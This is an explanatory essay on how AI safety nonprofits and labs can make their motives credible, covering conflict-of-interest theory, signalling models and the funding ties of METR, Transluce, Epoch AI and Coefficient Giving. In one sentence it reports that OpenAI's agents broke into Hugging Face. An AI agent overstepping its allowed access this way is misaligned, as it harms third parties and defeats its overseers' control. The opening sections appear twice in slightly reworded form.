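# How AI safety organizations make their stated motives credible to outsiders

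## Why stated motives are hard to believe, and what can make them believable

A safety-focused organization is a nonprofit or company that says reducing the dangers of advanced AI is a main reason it exists. These dangers range from criminals using AI in cyberattacks to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Some of the organizations are nonprofits that do research, test AI models, campaign for laws or give grants. The Center for AI Safety, for example, combines research with advocacy. Others are safety-branded labs, which are companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and present safety as part of their mission and identity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also describes its mission in these terms.

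AI labs and safety nonprofits both say they act for the public good, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them. A legislator who takes a lab's advice on a bill may end up writing rules that suit the lab. A donor rarely sees how well a nonprofit spends the money. A hospital that buys an AI model relies partly on the developer's word about testing. A job seeker may turn down better pay because she believes in the mission. Voters have to decide how much regulation to ask for.

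AI companies' motives became a subject of public argument in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own systems could endanger humanity. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that people were asking what the companies had to gain. The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the suspicious answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some critics think the warnings are hype, because a product capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. On this theory, if AI is considered too dangerous for most companies, a few large ones will have the market to themselves.

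Alexander rejects all of these theories. He argues that researchers outside the companies are also worried, and he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

Some doubters, though, share the safety organizations' fears about AI. On November 18, 2026, before Anthropic's public share sale, the Center for AI Safety, itself a safety-focused organization, joined a statement attacking the company's safety branding. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's complaint that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, even as it warns that such AI could escape human control.

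### Motive, influence and competence

Alexander's evidence works well against one accusation, that the leaders do not believe their own warnings. If someone was afraid of AI before founding an AI company, the company's interests cannot have produced the fear. But the same person may now own many shares, and we can learn little from the old warnings about whether those shares sway a decision to release a model or a view on which laws Congress should pass. We can learn nothing from them about whether the company is good at safety work.

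Outsiders can ask whether an organization's motive is sincere, whether its judgment is free of influence, and whether it is competent. People often argue about one of these questions while believing that they are arguing about another. An organization can do well on one and badly on another. A founder who honestly fears AI may still find reasons why a particular model is safe enough to sell. A nonprofit with the best intentions and no money at stake may publish poor research. A cynical company with demanding customers may test its models very well, which could be enough for those customers. A donor who cannot check the work has more reason to care about sincerity.

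### What counts as a conflict of interest

The question about influence has a long history in medicine, where drug companies pay for much of the research on their own drugs. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). On his definition, a professional has a conflict when her circumstances tend to give a secondary interest, such as money, too much influence over her judgment about a primary interest, such as the health of a patient. The primary interest is the purpose of the work. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate and do harm only when they outweigh the primary one. The definition also applies to institutions. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* applied it to the bodies that write treatment guidelines for doctors.

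A conflict of interest is a set of conditions that creates a risk of biased judgment, so it exists whether or not anyone's judgment was actually biased. An AI researcher who owns shares in a lab and evaluates that lab's model has a conflict even if her report is perfectly fair. Pointing this out doesn't accuse her of bias, and the conflict remains even if she says she would never let money affect her judgment. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) explains why the rules address circumstances rather than motives. Investigating how much each interest influenced a particular decision would intrude on people's privacy. It would also rarely produce a reliable result, because outsiders don't know the decision maker and even decision makers don't always know their own motives.

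Thompson objects to the phrase "the appearance of a conflict" because every conflict of interest is defined from the standpoint of people who cannot see what motivated the decision maker. Calling a conflict merely apparent suggests that a real one begins only once someone has acted badly, which would make it misconduct rather than a conflict of interest.

Conflicts vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large compared with a person's usual income, when the tie is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The harm is greater when more people bear the consequences and when nobody independent reviews the decision. By these measures, an executive who holds most of her wealth in a lab's shares and can approve a release alone has a severe conflict. A junior engineer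 there who owns a few shares and has a supervisor checking her work has a mild one.

Strong opinions are a harder case, and an important one for nonprofits. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that a personal interest in a subject is part of being a researcher. By that reasoning, a nonprofit's conviction that AI is dangerous creates no conflict by itself. But Thompson lists professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends among secondary interests. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous has something to lose if it turns out safe, and I would expect that interest to be hard to separate from ordinary conviction.

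## Why stated motives are hard to believe, and what can make them believable

A safety-focused organization is a nonprofit or company that names reducing the dangers of advanced AI as one of its main purposes. These dangers range from criminals using AI in cyberattacks to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Some are nonprofits that do research, test AI models, campaign for laws or give grants. The Center for AI Safety, for example, combines research with advocacy. Others are safety-branded labs, which build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and present safety as part of their mission and identity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also presents itself this way.

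AI labs and safety nonprofits both say they act for the public good, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them. A legislator who takes a lab's advice on a bill may end up writing rules that suit the lab. A donor rarely sees how well a nonprofit spends the money. A hospital that buys an AI model relies partly on the developer's word about testing, and a job seeker may turn down better pay because she believes in the mission. Voters have to decide how much regulation to ask for.

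In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own systems could endanger humanity, and people began to argue publicly about what the companies had to gain (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The blogger Scott Alexander collected the critics' theories in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Some critics think the warnings are hype, because a product powerful enough to kill everyone must also be powerful enough to do office work. Others think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they should restrain. On this theory, if AI is treated as too dangerous for most companies, a few large ones get the market to themselves.

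Alexander rejects all of these theories. He argues that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He adds that the leaders of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies.

Some doubters, though, share the concern about AI's dangers. On November 18, 2026, before Anthropic's initial public offering, critics released a statement attacking the company's safety branding. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement. The critics complain that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

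### Motive, influence and competence

Alexander's evidence is strong against one accusation, that the leaders do not believe their own warnings. If someone feared AI before founding an AI company, the company's interests cannot have caused that fear. But the same person may now own a large block of shares, and the old warnings are weak evidence of whether those shares influence a decision to release a model or an opinion on which laws Congress should pass. The warnings are also no evidence of whether the company is good at safety work.

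When people argue about an organization, they often confuse whether its motive is sincere, whether its judgment is free of influence, and whether it is competent. An organization can meet one of these standards and fail another. A founder who honestly fears AI may still find reasons to think their own model is safe enough to sell. A nonprofit with the best intentions and no money at stake may publish poor research. A cynical company with demanding customers may test its models very well, and that could be enough for those customers. A donor who cannot check the work has more reason to care about sincerity.

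### What counts as a conflict of interest

Medicine has long faced the question about influence, since drug companies pay for research on their own drugs. In *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave what became a standard definition. A conflict of interest exists where a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have too much influence on how a professional judges a primary interest, such as the health of a patient. The primary interest is the purpose of the work. Secondary interests are mostly legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh it. The definition applies to institutions as well as people, and *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* used it to examine the bodies that write treatment guidelines for doctors.

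A conflict of interest is a situation that carries a risk of biased judgment, so it exists whether or not anyone's judgment was actually biased. A researcher who owns shares in a lab and evaluates that lab's model has a conflict even if her report is perfectly fair. Pointing this out doesn't accuse her of bias, and she doesn't resolve the conflict by saying she would never let money affect her judgment. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, explained why the rules are based on circumstances rather than motives. An inquiry into how much each interest influenced a decision would intrude on people's privacy and would rarely reach a reliable result, because outsiders do not know the decision maker and decision makers do not always know their own motives.

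Thompson objects to rules against "the appearance of a conflict" because all conflicts of interest involve appearances. The people who worry about them cannot see what moved the decision maker. Calling a conflict merely apparent suggests that a real one begins only once someone has acted badly, but acting badly is misconduct, not a conflict of interest.

Conflicts vary in severity, which Thompson measures by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large compared with typical incomes in the profession, when the tie is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. The potential harm is greater when the decision has wider effects and when nobody independent reviews it. By these measures, an executive who holds most of her wealth in a lab's shares and can approve a release alone has a severe conflict. A junior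 engineer at the same lab, with a few shares and a supervisor who checks her work, has a milder one.

Strong opinions are a harder case, and an important one for nonprofits. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* treats a personal interest in a subject as part of being a researcher. By that reasoning, a nonprofit's conviction that AI is dangerous creates no conflict by itself. But Thompson lists professional advancement, recognition and favors to friends among secondary interests. Someone whose career depends on AI being dangerous has something to lose if it turns out to be safe, and it is hard to separate that stake from ordinary conviction.

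### Cheap talk

An organization can say "We act for the public good" just as easily when it is false as when it is true. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when such statements are informative, using the example of Sally, whose employer does not know whether her ability is high or low. Suppose Sally would enjoy a demanding job if her ability is high and hate it if her ability is low. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and bad work is hard to detect, Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She will claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her answer.

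Stated motives are usually hard to believe because sincere and insincere organizations both want outsiders to think their intentions are good.

Talk can still carry some information when the two sides' interests overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the reports can be.

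A nonprofit can sometimes make a vague warning credible when an exact one would not be. Suppose it knows how dangerous a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and wants an official to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher than it is. If it gave an exact figure, the official would subtract 0.1 to correct for the exaggeration, the nonprofit would add another 0.1 to compensate, and so on. But it can credibly say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The official then assumes the average of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At a true danger of 0.3, the nonprofit would like her to assume 0.4, which is equally far from both averages. It therefore prefers "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to misreport. If it wanted her to overestimate the danger by 0.25 or more, even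 this two-level report would not be credible, and she would learn nothing from it.

This works only if the official knows how biased the organization is, which gives organizations a practical reason to identify and disclose their interests before trying anything more elaborate. It also suggests that officials would be sensible to listen the way Farrell and Rabin say people do, starting with the usual meaning of the words and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so a bare statement of good intentions may be slightly more credible than the model implies.

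### Costly signals

An action may persuade people when a statement does not. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could learn about workers' ability from their education even if education taught nothing useful. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. An amount of education *y* costs less able workers *y* and able workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers won't meet the requirement if *y*\* is above 1, because the extra 1 in wages wouldn't cover their cost. Able workers will meet it if *y*\*/2 is below 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly.

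The same reasoning applies to a lab that wants people to believe in its motives. Suppose that belief is worth 100 to it, in customers, recruits and goodwill from officials, and that some safety measure costs 120. A sincere lab also cares about the safety gain itself and values it at 60. Its net cost is therefore 60, less than the 100 it earns from belief, and it acts. An insincere lab faces the full 120 and does not. Now let belief become worth 130, perhaps because large customers have started to insist on safety:

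| | Belief is worth 100 | Belief is worth 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere lab | 100 + 60 − 120 = 40: acts | 130 + 60 − 120 = 70: acts |
| Insincere lab | 100 − 120 = −20: does not act | 130 − 120 = 10: acts |

If being believed is worth 130, both labs adopt the measure, so it no longer helps outsiders tell them apart, though it may still make the model safer. The measure works as a signal only when being believed is worth between 60 and 120. Below 60, neither lab adopts it, so outsiders still can't tell which one is sincere.

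A large expense says little about an organization's sincerity if an insincere one would have found it just as worthwhile. Spence calls the difference in cost between the types a critical assumption of the model. Evidence that a lab adopted a measure partly for its reputation doesn't settle much either. The sincere lab in the example did the same, because the safety gain alone, at 60, would not have covered the price.

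A 2023 brief on AI from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, uses "costly signal" somewhat differently, to mean a statement or action that costs the sender something if it backs down. A public promise to test models commits the sender in this way. Other signals have up-front costs, like building a testing facility, or recurring costs, like continuing verification. Some up-front costs are partly offset later, as when research into more interpretable models proves useful. The brief warns that audiences can misread all of these signals. A public promise is also weak because breaking it hurts the sender only if someone notices and cares.

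### How far an act should move belief

Real acts seldom sort organizations perfectly. Some sincere ones fail to act because they are short of money, and some insincere ones act because they expect a large reward. The useful quantity is then the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the act is if the stated motive is real than if it is not. The rule for updating is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

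Suppose an outsider gives even odds, 1 to 1, that an organization is sincere. The organization then does something that 80% of sincere organizations would do and 40% of insincere ones would. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the outsider's belief rises from 50% to 67%. For a skeptic who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the same act also doubles the odds, but only to 2 to 9, or about 18%, so the two still disagree.

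Failure to act is also evidence. In this example, 20% of sincere organizations and 60% of insincere ones would do nothing. That is a ratio of one third, which lowers belief in an organization's sincerity from 50% to 25%. Nearly every organization would publicly state good intentions, so such a statement has a ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's belief.

The 80% and the 40% are estimates of how organizations would behave, and nobody can look them up. Much of the disagreement over real decisions by AI labs is about those two numbers. Two acts that each have a ratio of 2 raise even odds to 4 to 1 only if each adds new evidence, and two announcements from one publicity campaign probably do not.

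### Statements against interest

An admission that hurts the speaker deserves more weight than self-praise. Almost any lab would announce that its model passed a safety test, but few would announce a failure that outsiders could not have discovered, unless it had happened.

American courts rely on this idea. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* generally exclude secondhand statements, but when the speaker is unavailable to testify, they allow a statement so contrary to her interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. The Supreme Court limited this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted to carrying it and said it belonged to a man named Williamson. The admission hurt Harris, but the accusation did not and might even have earned him a shorter sentence. The Court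 held that the damaging parts of a confession do not make the rest credible, since mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie. Four justices would have excluded everything Harris said, because he had already been caught with the cocaine and had little left to lose by confessing.

A lab might say, "This technology could be catastrophic, so careful companies like ours should build it first." Only the first half could be against the lab's interest, and it doesn't support the second. Even the first half may serve the lab's interest. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can advertise how powerful the technology is. A specific admission, such as that a product on sale failed a named test, is harder to turn into an advertisement, though it counts for less if journalists already had the story.

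Advice can also go against the adviser's interest. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) draws on a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert to argue that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can give a leader information that a neutral adviser cannot. As an invented example, suppose that an adviser with AI investments opposes 10% of good AI projects and 40% of bad ones. His objection multiplies the odds that a project is bad by four. An objection from a neutral adviser who opposes 30% of good projects and 70% of bad ones multiplies those odds by only 2.3. The calculation assumes that the listener knows which way the first adviser is biased.

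Outsiders rely on all of this because they can't look inside the organizations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors deep access to companies' private information, so that even strong skeptics can have "justified confidence" without companies "grading their own homework". Where such audits work, outsiders don't have to guess as much about motives.

An organization that wants people to believe its stated motives first needs to identify its conflicting interests, such as funding and personal ties at a nonprofit or commercial interests at a lab. It can then disclose them, give some power to people who don't share them, make public commitments, and let outsiders check the results. When it lobbies, it has to be believable even though it has a stake in the outcome. Over the years, the sacrifices it makes become a track record. Polls and experiments can show which of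 these steps change outsiders' trust, but which ones should change it is a separate question.

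## Funding and personal ties of safety nonprofits

Safety nonprofits earn little from sales, so they depend on donors. Many donors who worry about AI made their money in AI or own shares in AI companies, and many of the people qualified to do safety work have friends or former colleagues at those companies. Much of this information is public. An outsider can start with a nonprofit's funding page, look up its funders in grant databases and tax filings, and check where the funders' wealth comes from. Most of the public information about personal ties is in staff biographies and news reports.

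### Kinds of tie

A nonprofit can be tied to the AI industry in at least seven ways, from the most direct to the least:

1. An AI company pays it, for example to test a model.
2. An AI company gives it free computing or free use of models, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise.
3. Employees of an AI company donate to it. The company doesn't control these gifts, but the donors often hold much of their wealth in its shares.
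4. Its donors own shares in AI companies without working there.
5. Its staff have friends, spouses or past jobs at AI companies.
6. Its staff hope to work at an AI company later and would rather not make enemies there.
7. It needs a company's permission to examine the next model, so a harsh report could cost it access.

A direct tie can be minor. By Thompson's measures of severity, a $30,000 contract matters little to a nonprofit that spends $20 million a year, while an evaluator's marriage to a lab board member could matter a good deal, even though no money changes hands. Friendships, career hopes and the fear of losing access also don't appear in accounts or tax filings.

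### METR, Transluce and Epoch AI

METR tests AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR described a narrower rule in March 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* That rule excluded money from AI companies, their executives and people METR worked with directly on major risk decisions, though METR said it was usually stricter in practice.

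METR does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies, tokens being the units in which they measure use of their models. METR's funding statement doesn't give the tokens' dollar value.

METR's named donors include the Audacious Project (a funding program housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation. METR also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances that fund, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn also led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Some of METR's support therefore comes indirectly from an early Anthropic investor. Outsiders can't tell how much because METR's donor list doesn't give amounts.

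Donations through pooled funds, including those of the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, are even harder to trace. If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and the fund's managers then choose METR, the employee has not directed the gift, and it is unclear from the wording of METR's ban whether the ban would cover it.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, accepts donations from employees of AI developers and publishes the share of its revenue that comes from them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. None came from the companies themselves. By November 2026 Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, and it holds no shares in AI developers.

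Together, the two figures mean that at least 38% of Transluce's revenue originated in AI companies. The true share could be higher because Transluce counts only donors who worked for an AI developer when they gave. The 32% would therefore exclude a gift from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with millions in shares. Anthropic's employees also gave more than five times as much as OpenAI's, so a suspicious reader could accuse Transluce of going easy on Anthropic or being hard on OpenAI. Losing all the Anthropic donors would cost Transluce nearly a third of its revenue. But they presumably decide separately, and Transluce would lose much less by annoying one of them than by annoying a foundation that funds it.

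Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI trends and builds tests of AI ability, takes donations and also does paid work for AI companies. Its *Funders* page lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) between June 2022 and October 2026, totaling $47.8 million. The most recent, for $22.7 million, accounts for almost half of that. The other listed donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied about 96% of the total. These figures leave out donations under $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and Epoch's income from contracts.

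Epoch AI's contract work includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic, and the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark for OpenAI. Epoch aims to charge at least what industry consultants would, but its list of this work doesn't show what each company paid. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. These stocks also give it some financial interest in the success of the industry it measures.

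To compare the three organizations properly, an outsider would need METR's donations by amount, the sources of Transluce's other 62%, and Epoch's income from each AI company.

### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving makes grants and advises donors. Most of the money it grants comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient, which Tuna chairs.

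Coefficient doesn't hide its dominance. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) conceded that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". In May 2026 its staff wrote in a recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants that year. The *AI safety funder bulletin* has estimates for the rest of the field, and its largest funders are these:

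| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

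Coefficient accounts for about 75% of these sums for 2025 and 56% for 2026. Both percentages are rough because many entries are best guesses from public information and some money may be counted twice.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower estimate of Coefficient's share since 2017, 30% to 40%, which is probably wrong. The estimate is based on $336 million in AI safety grants, but the article also gives $336 million as Coefficient's spending on all causes since 2011. The true total for all causes is about 20 times as large, at $7 billion according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The bulletin's figure for AI safety in 2025 alone is also above $336 million.

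Concentrated funding matters partly because a group that loses its main funder has few others to turn to. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. One funder's preferences can then determine which work gets done. For example, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff also create organizations by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the new group start quickly. The gaps they listed in May included specialized outside auditors.

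Funding has been uneven at Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems safe even if the systems try to subvert the safeguards. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and that the tax filing does not show which donors stopped giving. In November 2025, Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach.

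### The Anthropic stake

Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, but he was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and a nonvoting observer on its board. In early 2025, he and Tuna transferred the Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a *New York Times* report of November 19, 2026, quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

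The recipient of the stake could be Good Ventures, but the tax filings summarized on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page end in June 2024, before the transfer, so they can't confirm this. As of that date, the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets and had paid out $377 million for charity over the year. To judge how serious the conflict is, outsiders would also need to know the size of the stake, who votes the shares, and whether the proceeds will fund AI safety grants.

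Transferring the Anthropic shares to the nonprofit removed the couple's personal profit. But if the nonprofit funds AI safety work, its grants can still grow with Anthropic's share price, so the organizations that receive them also have an interest in that price rising. Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which would normally go against a shareholder's financial interest. He has less to lose personally now that he has given the shares away, although his philanthropy could still lose a great deal of money.

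Coefficient has since adopted a clearer rule for its investments in AI and biosecurity companies. It will immediately donate any shares it receives to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in those companies. The stated aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent. But the rule applies to future equity, so it doesn't resolve the questions about the older Anthropic stake.

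### Anthropic's employees as donors

Anthropic's founders and employees could soon outspend Moskovitz. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. In March, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Much of this money may go to global health or animal welfare. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

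Some donations from Anthropic employees will probably go to organizations that examine the company. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Transformer, which reported this, also found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from lab employees. Transformer discloses that its own primary funder is Coefficient.

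Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on what AI companies are worth. The extent of this dependence varies by organization. A crash in Anthropic's shares could quickly reduce donations to Transluce, but it would affect METR mainly through the people and organizations that fund its funders.

### The case against the evaluators' independence

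In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published a letter about embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. In it, the Forum called for AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asked in response whether the Forum's own members would qualify.

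Bak-Coleman first traced how staff moved between organizations. Page Hedley, who runs the member organization Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI, Georgetown's CSET and Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman then traced the funding and found a pattern of billionaires investing in AI companies and funding charities that set up evaluators. Many of these people and groups are connected through effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good.

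Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were nonprofits financed by oil investors. He thinks few people would accept a nonprofit's legal status as proof that the investors had no influence. He also applies METR's own conflict-of-interest test to the whole field. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a tie would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

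He expects supporters to reply that some billionaires have given their stakes away and that some former lab employees have sold their shares. He answers that the problem is structural, whatever the individuals intend, and that evaluators can't provide legitimate oversight unless the public sees them as independent.

The argument is weaker on how much each tie matters. A brief advisory role and a multimillion-dollar grant look the same on a map of connections, and almost any small technical field would look densely connected on one. The oil comparison is also imperfect, because some of the AI donors are publicly asking the companies to slow down. Still, Bak-Coleman is right that outsiders cannot see what passes through these connections, and that the evaluators are asking for the public's trust.

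Political critics have singled out METR's staff. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. METR had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

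A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. This is only a partial answer, because board appointments usually follow weeks or months of talks. An outsider would want to know when the talks began and whether the investigator knew about them. Because marriage is such a close personal tie, it also matters whether someone without that tie checked either spouse's conclusions.

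The critics have interests too. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, and discrediting outside evaluators helps that case. Some of the accusations also imply opposite biases. Evaluators would be expected to exaggerate AI's dangers if effective altruism influenced them, and to play them down if AI companies did. Both could be true of different people or reports, but a critic who makes both accusations should say which bias a given report shows.

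### How supporters answer

Supporters of the field point out that hardly anyone else would fund this work at first. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that an interest in AI safety seemed "a lot weirder" ten years ago, and that organizations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015, years before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic shares cannot explain why it started making them. But like the AI founders' old warnings, this history is weak evidence about what influences its grants now.

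The funding base for safety nonprofits appears to be broadening, but much of the new money comes from AI. Estimates for 2026 suggest that Coefficient Giving's share of the field's funding is falling, although at Epoch AI the latest grant increased Coefficient's share. Coefficient says many of its top grantees want to receive only a minority of their money from any single source. If a group caps Good Ventures at half of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere allows it to accept another from Good Ventures. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the new money. A nonprofit that replaced half of its Coefficient grant with OpenAI Foundation money would have more funders but also a more direct tie to an AI company.

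AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Berger says the government institutes that test AI have had trouble keeping staff. Grantmakers come from the same circle, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members have close personal ties to groups that benefit from its grants. The OpenAI Foundation also recently hired a senior Coefficient colleague of Berger's to lead its work on disease. Scarce expertise is a good reason for an evaluator to hire someone from Anthropic, but a much weaker reason to put that person in charge of judging Anthropic.

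### What would show a distorted finding

The last reply is that a tie does not prove that anyone distorted a result. Showing distortion would take evidence about the findings themselves.

Researchers could compare what evaluators with and without industry money concluded about the same model, or check whether an evaluator's reports became milder after a large donor arrived. Drafts or emails might reveal that someone softened a conclusion. Later events could also expose mistakes and show whether they tended to favor the company. Suppose ten of an evaluator's conclusions about its donors' company turned out to be wrong, and nine of those errors favored the company. If errors in both directions were equally likely and independent, a result at least that lopsided in the company's favor would happen only about 1% of the time. That would be strong evidence of bias toward the company, but it wouldn't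 show that money had caused the bias, since an evaluator who shared the company's view of AI might make the same mistakes.

Influence over which questions people study is harder to detect, because unfunded research produces no report to check. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone doesn't show this, since Coefficient may doubt that the group's strategy works. A list of rejected proposals would be more revealing, especially if Coefficient had repeatedly passed over strong proposals for binding limits on AI companies in favor of weaker ones that the companies liked.

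None of these critics has produced evidence of a distorted finding. Bak-Coleman's argument is based on structure and public perception, and the attacks on METR that Curi described are about relationships. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants, but objected that no mechanism would prevent such influence.

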